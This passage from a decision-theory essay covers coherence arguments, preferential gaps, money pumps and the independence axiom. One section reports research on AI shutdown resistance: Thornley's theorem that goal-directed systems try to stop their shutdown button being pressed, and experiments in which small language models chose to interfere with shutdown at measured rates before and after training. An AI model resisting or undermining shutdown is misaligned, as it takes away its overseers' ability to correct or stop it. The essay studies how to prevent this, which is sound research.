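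1. Put each option in a group of its own. Whenever there are no preferences between the members of two groups, merge them, and continue until no more merging is possible. The system then has no preference between members of the same group, and at least one preference between members of any two different groups.
2. Suppose the system prefers t, in one group, to s, in another, and let s′ be a different member of s's group. If the system had no preference between s′ and t, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, since it has none between s′ and s either. So it must have a preference between s′ and t.
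3. It can't prefer s′ to t, because it would then also prefer s′ to s, and these belong to the same group. So it prefers t to s′.
4. Repeating this reasoning shows that the system prefers every member of t's group to every member of s's group.
5. The groups therefore form a line from worst to best. Number them in order, and each option's utility is the number of its group.

So a system either already has a utility function or can gain by making its preferences more complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximizers are stable, because any other system has a reason to keep making contracts until no strong incompleteness remains. John and David reach this point whatever the result of the draw. If both vetoes are removed, the pair ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If David keeps his veto, the ranking is the same except that pepperoni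 and anchovy are in the same group.

That tie depends on the menu being short. Suppose someone adds a pepperoni pizza with a free drink, and David still likes anchovy better. The pair prefers pepperoni with the drink to plain pepperoni but can't rank either against anchovy, so its preferences are strongly incomplete again and it needs another contract.

The proof also yields only a ranking of definite options, not gambles. An expected-utility maximizer must satisfy independence as well, and one reader suspected that contracts of this kind might make preferences complete but cause them to violate independence. Wentworth thought the idea worth investigating.

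A contract has no value if the trades it covers can never happen. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader imagined a version in which John and David can each be alive or dead, and John can be free or in prison. A contract like the one for pizzas would require exchanging "John in prison, David dead" for "John dead, David alive", and later exchanging that for "John free, David dead". The second exchange would require John to come back to life. Another reader answered that if a trade can never happen, the pair's attitude to it doesn't affect what they do, so they may still act like a utility maximizer.

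Thornley objected that filling a gap does not always reduce the chance of a missed gain. Suppose a system must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of a slightly improved A, and half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of a slightly improved B. Making the system always choose A, or always choose B, does not help, because either way it misses an improvement half the time. Wentworth suspects that small examples like this work only because they assume most trades can never happen. He expects such exact balances to matter much less in a world with many opportunities.

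### What the contract takes for granted

John and David have to agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John is convinced that nobody will ever offer them pepperoni. He thinks he can only lose mushroom pizzas by giving up his veto, so he won't sign. David won't give up his own veto without getting something in return. Wentworth and Lorell accept that there may be no suitable probabilities when beliefs differ, but suggest that bets or insurance could replace the contract. For example, John might bet David that nobody will offer them pepperoni.

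Someone also has to enforce the contract. In the 2 cases out of 9 in which David keeps his veto, John's expected utility falls to 2.96, less than without a contract, so he would like to back out after the draw. Even if both men lose their vetoes, John may have a mushroom pizza when the last offer is anchovy, and he would then have to accept a worse pizza and get nothing in return. A single mind or machine might avoid this problem by changing its preferences directly, but separate people need a court, a reputation to protect, or some other reason to keep their word.

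Contracts also take effort to write, and members may have private information. One reader of the post cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. When a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, generally no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both could gain, unless money comes in from outside. John could similarly try to get better terms by exaggerating how much he dislikes anchovy.

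More strangely, the example has John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Suppose there is no contract and the first of the three offers is anchovy. John accepts because he prefers anchovy to cheese. But David will then block everything except sausage, which leaves John with an expected utility of 2.08. Keeping the cheese and waiting would give him more than 2.6, so he would have vetoed the anchovy if he had looked ahead.

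Wentworth and Lorell point out this inconsistency. They suggest it may be realistic when a designer, or evolution, chooses in advance the preferences of a system that doesn't look ahead. Alternatively, John and David could look ahead at every trade and judge each pizza partly by what they might later exchange it for. Those values would change over time. If people often offer sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza has extra value early on and loses it as the last offer approaches. A fixed ranking of pizzas would then not be enough, and the contract would have to specify what to do as circumstances change.

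Thornley argued that a system that doesn't look ahead never finds out what it missed, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences. If it does look ahead, it can take the gain by planning its trades together, without filling the gaps in its preferences, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule for doing so. On this view, the contract shows only what a designer with foresight could do for a system without it. Wentworth answered that even a system with foresight doesn't know which trades it will be offered. When John and David are offered anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replied that a system can take such uncertainty into account when it plans.

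Finally, John and David must choose among the many contracts that would help them both:

| Chance that John gives up his veto | Chance that David gives up his veto | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 3.024 | 3.096 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 3.072 | 3.072 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.104 | 3.056 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3.120 | 3.024 |

The second row is the best David can get without making John worse off, and the last row is the best John can get without making David worse off. Their preferences don't determine which contract is right. We can't choose by adding up their utilities, because multiplying all of David's numbers by ten would change the total without changing anything he wants.

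Soares accepts this and says the members also need to know what each of them considers fair. He mentions a rule for dividing a sum between two people that gives each person a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. Here that would be 3.072 for John and 3.060 for David, and the contract with the 7/9 lottery gives both at least that much.

Negotiations can still fail. One reader imagined John and David on a desert island, waiting for a rescue boat with room for only one of them. The reader thought one man would be more likely to kill the other than to agree to stay behind. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a breakdown in bargaining could leave a committee with preferences it would have liked to improve.

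They still see the argument as a challenge to economists: "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" If vetoes in a real market block gains for everyone, an outsider could arrange the contract and charge for it. A reader gave the example of neighbors who keep vetoing each other's building projects. An entrepreneur could offer them a deal in which each gives up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities.

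Insurance already does some of this, since full insurance would keep the weights of Cochrane's representative consumer from shifting. Where insurance is missing, there may be unclaimed profits, or the contracts may cost more than they are worth. The lack of a representative agent is therefore weak evidence of unclaimed profits.

### Members with different time preferences

Even a committee that agrees on everything else may not become a simple utility maximizer if its members discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with someone who has two aims, work and play, and spends each day on one or the other. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. If we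 simply add the two kinds of value, the main plans are worth:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice, so they play and put off work again. If they repeat this forever, they end up with the worst plan in the table, even though each aim is consistent by itself.

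Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that the group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the group's value for any plan is a fixed weighted sum of the members' values. Pitis notes that this step fails unless everyone uses the same probabilities. The proof also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent's preferences about tomorrow don't change when tomorrow comes.

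Now suppose the work member likes two plans for tomorrow equally, but the play member prefers one of them. Only the play member's opinion affects the group's comparison, so the group must discount the difference between the plans at the play member's rate. If instead only the work member prefers one plan to the other, the same reasoning shows that the group must discount at the work member's rate. The group can't do both unless the rates are equal.

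The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. Each day, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so after one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing for another day and then starting work is now worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 3 = 2.68. Starting work immediately is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, so the person goes to work as planned.

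The merged agent has to remember the changing balance between the members, so merging this committee doesn't get rid of internal state. One number for each member is enough, and the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. Its rewards, unlike the members' own, can't depend only on the present situation.

Pitis also doubts that a group should follow such an agreement forever, because the preferences of the first day, or the first generation, would then control everything that comes later. If the group reset the weights every ten days, say, the person would play on one day in ten. Pitis prefers to let the old weights fade. If they fade slowly enough, the person still plays once and then works, but the early preferences eventually stop counting. However, the group is then no longer perfectly consistent over time.

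### Does an incoherent system have a reason to change?

John and David can each judge the contract by preferences that it doesn't change. A system with circular preferences has no fixed standard like this, and Grace asks in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* why it should want to become coherent. The diner who pays to go around the circle of pizzas ends up a penny poorer, but each exchange was an improvement by the diner's own preferences. It isn't obvious why the diner should count the overall loss and ignore the gain from each exchange.

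Grace also imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. This person might sell an apple for $2 and then buy one for $1, gaining a dollar. They would be just as willing to do the reverse and lose a dollar. If each step leaves them indifferent, they are implicitly indifferent between any two amounts of money. By that standard, they could regard becoming either more or less coherent as an improvement.

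A reader answered with an example about plates. People might choose five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones over the five lovely plates alone, because spares are useful. They might then prefer five decent plates to the larger set because the average quality is higher, and prefer the five lovely plates to the decent ones for the same reason. If each exchange costs a quarter, most people would soon notice that they have the same plates as three exchanges ago and less money, and would stop trading.

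This comparison deserves more weight than the others because it covers the whole circle of exchanges. Each exchange improves the set in some respect, but completing the circle costs money and improves nothing. The reader suggests that people have a general preference for not working against themselves, which leads them to change their habits when they notice such a circle. That would give them a reason of their own to change, but a system without this further preference could keep going around without finding anything wrong.

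Systems with preferential gaps might fill them because they have no reason not to. A system that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the system might choose y. But if it has no preference between x and y, gaining one will only lead it to choose something it already found acceptable. Thornley regards this as a serious problem for anyone who wants a system to keep its gaps. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap can lead the system to make other choices that look bad by its current preferences, but a short version of the argument had not convinced him.

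Selection can also make systems more coherent, even if they have no reason of their own to become so. In reply to Grace, another reader pointed out that creatures that run in circles waste energy and tend to die out. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, describes a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. This wastes a great deal of effort even if the executives aren't plotting against each other. A competitor with steadier priorities would waste less, even if nobody at either company had thought about coherence.

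The strength of this pressure depends on what else is in the environment. *Agency and Coherence* argues that an incoherent system in lifeless surroundings meets traps only by chance, while coherent agents look for incoherent ones to exploit. Most machine learning models train without other agents around them, so training puts less pressure on them to become coherent than competition would.

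## Can a system keep preferential gaps without losing out?

A dealer can take money from a system even if the system's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the person who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers the album in exchange for both, and the person accepts, having no preference either way. The dealer then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the person accepts for the same reason. They now have the egg again but have lost the dollar.

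### A loss that preferences permit

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It is a decision tree with two nodes. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album:

1. At the first node, the person can keep A and end the matter, or give it up and go on.
2. At the second node, the person can take either A− or B.

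The person prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. Giving up A and then taking A− is a dominated strategy, because the person could have kept A. They can make this mistake even if they know about both offers in advance.

In Gustafsson's version of the pizza pump, the diner's preferences require every step toward the loss. The pump here is non-forcing, meaning that the person's preferences permit each step but require none. The person could just as well refuse the first offer, or accept it and then keep the album. If they toss a fair coin at each node, they lose the dollar one time in four.

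A permitted loss still matters, because a system that often meets such offers will eventually lose something. Wentworth's committee would veto the first offer, but its vetoes can also make it miss a gain. Suppose the person owns only the egg, and the dealer first offers the album for the egg, then the egg and a dollar for the album. The committee refuses the first offer, so it never gets the dollar. The contract argument in *Why Not Subagents?* starts from missed gains like this one. To keep its gaps without losing out, a system needs a rule that avoids both the loss and the missed gain.

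### Remembering rejected options

Thornley proposes that a system should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the person may keep the album but may not take the egg without the dollar. The rule blocks every money pump against completeness, because such a pump has to leave the system with something worse than an option it turned down.

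The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made a system act against its preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided that the system's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it reasons backward from the last one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a system can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and it goes on. Since it looks ahead, at least one of Y and Z must be no worse than X. Otherwise it would have taken X.
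2. Suppose the rule then makes it act against a preference. For this to happen, the rule must forbid Y, because Y is worse than X, and leave only Z, which the system likes less than Y.
3. Z is therefore worse than Y, and Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning works for larger trees.

The rule requires the system to remember what it has turned down. Suppose two people own identical albums, and a dealer offers each of them an egg in exchange. The one who gave up an egg and a dollar for the album must refuse, while the one who inherited it may accept. Their preferences and options are the same, and only their memories differ. Internal state prevented any utility function from fitting in the vegetable market, but here it protects the system from loss.

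The system's memory of rejected options can be small. If its preferences are transitive, it can drop any rejected option that is worse than another, because the better one already rules out everything the worse one would.

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this hardly matters when we are designing an artificial system. The system only has to be able to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, and it clearly can. This is a good reply to the coherence argument, because that argument predicts what capable systems will do. Other philosophers also dispute the charge of irrationality. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley considers someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari, and argues that an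 agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

### Comparing whole plans

Thornley's proof does not cover systems that are uncertain about what will happen, and such systems sometimes cannot follow the rule. Someone might turn down £5 for a promising bet, lose the bet, and have to choose between £3 and £1. Both are worse than £5, so the rule forbids both.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* avoids this problem by comparing plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. The gambler's plan was to bet and then take the larger amount on offer. Taking £3 after losing is part of that plan, and the plan may still have been the best one available. Petersen defines three standards:

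- A system is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss.
- It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.
- It is invulnerable if it is both. Since every opportunistic system is also unexploitable, this amounts to being opportunistic.

Petersen's rule builds on strong maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under strong maximality, a system first discards every option that is worse than another available option. It then discards any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are none left to discard. It can choose any option that remains.

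For example, suppose someone prefers tea to water, is indifferent between water and coffee, and can't compare tea with coffee. They discard the water first and then the coffee, which leaves tea. If they discarded only the water, they might choose coffee, even though they think it no better than water.

This procedure doesn't work for all preferences. If the same person were also indifferent between tea and coffee, they would discard the water, then the coffee, then the tea, and have nothing left to drink. Bradley proves that the procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency. This condition, which Gorno and Monteiro call strong acyclicity, allows some preferences that are not transitive.

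Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a look backward:

1. At each point, the system applies strong maximality to the plans that are still available.
2. If several plans are left, it drops any that was less choiceworthy at an earlier point than another plan that is left.
3. It follows any of the plans that remain.

In the money pump, the plan that ends with the egg alone is worse than keeping the egg and the dollar, so the person rules it out at the start. After accepting the album, they have two plans left and no preference between them. Only the plan to keep the album was acceptable at the start, so they keep it. Looking back affects the choice only when the system has no preference between its options, so it never makes the system choose something it likes less than an available alternative.

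A person following the rule also gets the dollar that the committee missed, or something they find no worse. Keeping the egg alone is now an inferior plan, because they could end up with the egg and a dollar. So they accept the album, and then either keep it or exchange it for the egg and the dollar.

Petersen proves several results for systems with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

| How the system chooses | Main assumptions | What it avoids |
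|---|---|---|
| By strong maximality, without looking ahead | No uncertainty | Losses that its preferences compel |
| By Petersen's rule, reconsidering its plan at every step | No uncertainty | All sure losses and missed sure gains |
| By Petersen's rule, reconsidering its plan at every step | Uncertainty, stable preferences, and chances that do not depend on what the system plans to do afterwards | Following a plan it would earlier have rejected |
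| By Petersen's rule, reasoning backward from the end | Uncertainty and stable preferences | Following a plan it would earlier have rejected |

The assumption about chances fails if, for example, someone predicts what the system will do and fills a box with money accordingly. Reasoning backward works in such cases, but only with Petersen's rule. Strong maximality alone does not guarantee that a system reasoning backward will be opportunistic. A system that picks a plan at the start and never reconsiders is safe by construction.

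The assumption that preferences are stable is substantial, because it excludes systems whose goals change. Petersen also assumes that each system has a single set of probabilities, so the results cover committees whose members want different things but not committees whose members disagree about what is likely.

Gaps also make it harder to say which gambles a system should prefer. Suppose one ticket gives the egg and a dollar if a coin lands heads, and the album and a dollar if it lands tails. Another gives the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first ticket offers the same chances of better prizes, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires the person to prefer it. But however the coin lands, the person has no preference between the two tickets' prizes, so a principle called Statewise Maximality allows them not to prefer the first ticket. Francis and Gustafsson set out both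 principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen represents a system by a set of utility functions. Every function on which the extra dollar adds utility gives the first ticket a higher expected utility, so on this approach the person prefers the first ticket.

### Do the gaps close in practice?

A system that keeps its preferential gaps might still end up behaving just like a system with complete preferences, because avoiding one dominated plan after another could leave it with fewer and fewer options. Petersen calls this trammelling.

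In a part of the essay they wrote together, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen when a system can anticipate its choices. They distinguish what a system may choose, what it must choose, and what it actually chooses. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Any later choice it foresaw was already part of its plan, so none of the options open at the start have closed.

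An unforeseen choice can force a person to act as if they had no preferential gap. Suppose the person gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, believing that to be the dealer's last offer. The dealer then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. To avoid a loss, the person has to refuse, as they would if they preferred the album, even though they have no preference between the two.

Petersen proves limits on how far this can go, assuming that there are no chance events:

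- If unforeseen choices bring no new outcomes, no gaps close.
- If preferences are transitive, the choice between two incomparable outcomes stays open as long as no other outcome is better than either of them.
- Suppose the outcomes divide into classes, so that the system can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. There are then at least as many outcomes between which its choice stays open as there are classes.

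The last guarantee applies only if no improvement, however large, can bridge a gap, and this excludes many ordinary gaps. If the dealer added a million dollars to the egg, the person would surely prefer the egg and the money to the album. They can therefore compare that bundle with both the egg and the album, even though they can't compare the egg with the album, so the outcomes don't divide into separate classes. The pizza committee fails the condition too, because it can compare plain cheese with both pepperoni and mushroom.

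Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The system picks a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favored that plan. If we care about what the system will do, it doesn't help much that another plan was also permissible. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. Someone who picks the album today might pick the egg and the dollar from the same menu tomorrow, so we would make bad predictions if we inferred that they preferred the album.

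An example that Petersen gave in the discussion supports both of them. Suppose the person first chooses between the egg and an album with a dollar, and then between an egg with a dollar and the album. They keep both of the things they choose. Petersen's rule excludes only the egg followed by the album, because the opposite choices would have brought the same two objects with a dollar each. The other three combinations are permissible:

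| First choice | Second choice | A preference that would explain both |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg and dollar | Eggs over albums |
| Album and dollar | Album | Albums over eggs |
| Album and dollar | Egg and dollar | More money over less |

As Wentworth expected, each combination fits some utility function. But no single ranking of the four prizes permits all three combinations. A ranking that did would have to treat the options in each choice as equally good, which is inconsistent with wanting the dollar.

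Wentworth's objection becomes stronger if the system can also choose between plans at random. Suppose a finite committee has a plan that it cannot improve for one member without hurting another. By a standard result about convex sets, that plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, so the system acts like a utility maximizer with those weights while it follows the plan. The gap remains in the choice of weights, and it can reappear when the system makes a new plan.

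This answers half of the contract argument. If John and David followed Petersen's rule, they would give up a mushroom pizza for anchovy whenever that was part of a plan they both preferred to refusing. They would need no contract and have no reason to change their preferences, but they would also get the same kinds of gain a contract could bring. One reader objected to Petersen that the system avoids losses only because it already acts like a group of cooperating subagents. So a system can keep its gaps without losing out, but over a long series of choices that it foresees, it may behave much as Wentworth predicted.

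Another critic argued that anyone able to build a system with gaps and a rule to protect them could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need the rule. That may be a reason to expect few systems with gaps, unless someone wants the gaps for their own sake.

### Gaps and the shutdown problem

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being turned off. A system can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a system with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed. A system with complete preferences can avoid both problems only by being exactly indifferent, and exact indifference is much more fragile than a preferential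 gap.

In the 2025 version of the proposal, the system has preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. It may prefer a short life with more paperclips to an equally short one with fewer, but no number of paperclips makes it prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley counts a system as lacking a preference if it chooses at random, which raises the worry that it might resist shutdown at random. The answer is that a competent system never treats any length of life as impossible, so its real choices are between lotteries. For example:

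| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

A system that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's system compares the options separately for each length of life, and allowing shutdown is better for both lengths. It therefore allows shutdown if it will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Under further conditions, it adds up the expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Thornley describes its preferences as complete once it is in use, so its preferential gaps between definite lives affect only how it treats risk.

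Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks. Their agents can step on a button that delays shutdown, and they play many runs in what looks like the same grid. On run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

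λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is 0.9, a is how often the agent has already chosen that length of life, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in 8 of its first 10 runs. On the next run, a long life earns 0.73 times the usual reward and a short one 1.37 times. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing at random. On 200 new grids, the trained agents varied the length of their lives much more than ordinary agents did, and also collected a larger share of the coins available at each length.

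A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test on two small language models. In one of its 500 prompts, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, which would lower both scores by a point but raise its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. Training reduced the average probability of such interference from 62% to 30% in the model Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. Thornley's theory requires this probability to be zero. The models only picked from a list of answers, so the test is weak evidence about more capable systems that could actually resist shutdown.

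Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that Thornley's theorem shows the problem to be so hard, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and a system that cared about people's wishes would take that evidence into account. Thorstad also objects that the proposed solution makes agents give up things their owners want. If a fully neutral agent can extend its life from two steps to five and collect far more coins, it still chooses the short life half the time, however many coins it gives up. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, but its owner gets fewer coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out, since an agent that always chose the longer life would have the kind of preference they want to avoid.

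Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider gaps in human preferences rather than in the system's. They want AI systems that learn from people to allow for these gaps, because people who have to choose between answers they can't compare may choose differently each time. A system that doesn't allow for this may treat their choices as irrational and become less likely to defer to them. For shutdown itself, the paper gives up continuity, so that the system ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task.

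## Can a system that remembers past risks reject the independence axiom?

A system can rank every pair of options and still have no utility function if its preferences violate independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves the preference between them unchanged. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between lotteries. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, which pay as follows:

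| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose A over B, because A is certain. They also choose D over C, because both will probably pay nothing and D's prize is five times as large. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, shows why no utility function fits this pattern. Preferring A to B requires

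u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M) + 0.01 · u($0),

which simplifies to 0.11 · u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.01 · u($0). Preferring D to C requires exactly the opposite. The table shows where independence fails. Tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option one takes in each pair, and without that column A is identical to C and B to D.

People with this pattern can still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. One rule values a gamble by multiplying the size of each step up in utility by the square of the chance of getting at least that far, then adding the results. A is then worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. The rule therefore ranks A above B and D above C. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends rules of this general form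 as rational.

### The later choice

The usual objection to such preferences is that they lead people to abandon their own plans. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made the point in 1968 with an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. The decision tree has two stages:

1. At 9:00 someone draws a ball. If it is orange, they get a fixed prize and the game ends.
2. If it is white, they choose at 9:05 between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

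If the fixed prize is $1 million, a plan to take the sure million amounts to A, and a plan to gamble amounts to B. If the fixed prize is nothing, the same two plans amount to C and D. At 8:55, a person with Allais's preferences plans to take the million in the first version and to gamble in the second. But after a white ball, both versions offer the same choice, so someone who considers only what is still available will choose the same option in both and break one of the plans. Under the squared rule, the gamble is worth 2 · (10/11)² = 1.65 and the million is worth 1, so the person gambles in both versions, despite having planned to take the million in the first.

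*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how this kind of inconsistency can lose a person money. Suppose a person will receive lottery C if a coin lands heads and lottery B if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer offers to exchange C for D, or B for A, for a dollar, and the person accepts either way. Half a chance of C and half a chance of B gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Half a chance of D and half a chance of A gives the same odds, so the person has paid a dollar for the chances they started with. Someone who foresees both exchanges still loses money, because they will pay the dealer 50 cents before the toss to withdraw offers they could have refused for free.

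The economist Peter Hammond identified the assumption behind such arguments and called it consequentialism. This assumption, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name, is that a choice at any point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who satisfies it and always carries out their plans must also satisfy independence. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson point out a further assumption, called reduction, that people value a plan exactly as they value a one-off lottery with the same chances.

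A person can keep consequentialism and still avoid breaking plans by adopting only plans they expect to carry out. Economists call this sophisticated choice. With Raiffa's urn, someone using the squared rule would foresee choosing the gamble and plan on it from the start, even when the orange prize is $1 million. As Lotito notes, this person behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with the urn but still shows Allais's pattern in one-off choices.

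Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows that a single set of preferences over whole decision trees can generate sophisticated choice, without the game between present and future selves that people often use to describe it. However, sophisticated choosers still pay the 50 cents.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism and holds that a risk someone has run should still count in their later choices, even though it is over. So at 9:05, we put the 89% chance of an orange ball back into both options. When the orange prize is $1 million, the squared rule then gives the options values of 1 and 0.9901, as it did at 8:55, so the person takes the million.

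This also protects the person from the dealer. After heads, they still consider what they would have held after tails. They may pay for one of the two exchanges if it improves their overall chances, but they will never plan to pay for both, because the two together would only leave them with less money.

Machina's best-known example is about fairness. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. No utility function over who gets the treat allows this, because her indifference means that u(Abigail) equals u(Benjamin), and the coin toss then has the same expected utility as giving the treat to either child.

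Suppose the coin favors Abigail. Benjamin reminds his mother that she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only the future mattered, she would have to agree. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson give a further reason for the mother to refuse a second toss. If she would toss again whenever Abigail won, Benjamin's chance would be three quarters and Abigail's one quarter. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that a one-half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. On their account, a fair chance is a benefit that a child keeps even after losing, and the mother would take it away by ignoring the result. They apply this reasoning even when breaking the plan would do more good in total, such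 as when a third child could have had a slightly bigger treat without a toss.

But they don't think this defense works for Allais's choices. Someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can do so at 9:05 by taking the million, whatever the orange balls would have paid. So they expect this person to plan on the million in both versions of the urn, yet still prefer D to C when there is no later choice. These preferences are consistent if the person cares about when uncertainty ends, and so gives up reduction instead of consequentialism. Their argument is convincing for people with these motives, and Machina's reply is therefore stronger for the mother than for the gambler.

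### Commitment to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice differs from Machina's theory but leads to much the same behavior. In McClennen's theory, an agent compares whole plans at the start, chooses the best one and then follows it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent.

McClennen's and Machina's agents can differ when they have no plan. Suppose an agent enters Raiffa's draw without thinking about what to do after a white ball. McClennen's agent has made no commitment, so it can choose as if the game began at 9:05. Machina's agent still has to consider what an orange ball would have paid, because its preferences depend on the risk it faced, not on any decision it made about it.

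In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what the resolute agent prefers when it has to act. If it still prefers the gamble, it takes the million against its preference. If adopting the plan changed its preference, it escaped the money pump only by replacing the preferences it started with, which suggests that something was wrong with them. The agent might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and the past is a sunk cost.

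The last objection also applies to Machina, but it is hard to believe that the mother makes a sunk-cost mistake by refusing a second toss. Gustafsson accepts that ruling out some concerns as irrational goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. This weakens the coherence argument, which should hold whatever a system cares about. A system that counts past risks doesn't lose money to the dealer, so avoiding such losses gives it no reason to stop counting them.

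A more practical difficulty is deciding which past risks count. The person at the urn also risked a crash on the drive there, and may have held a losing lottery ticket last week. If every risk matters, the system has to remember its whole history and everything that could have happened but didn't. If only some matter, it needs a rule for where the decision tree begins. Expected-utility maximizers avoid this problem because a possibility that can no longer happen adds the same amount to the expected utility of every remaining option.

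### Free information and finer outcomes

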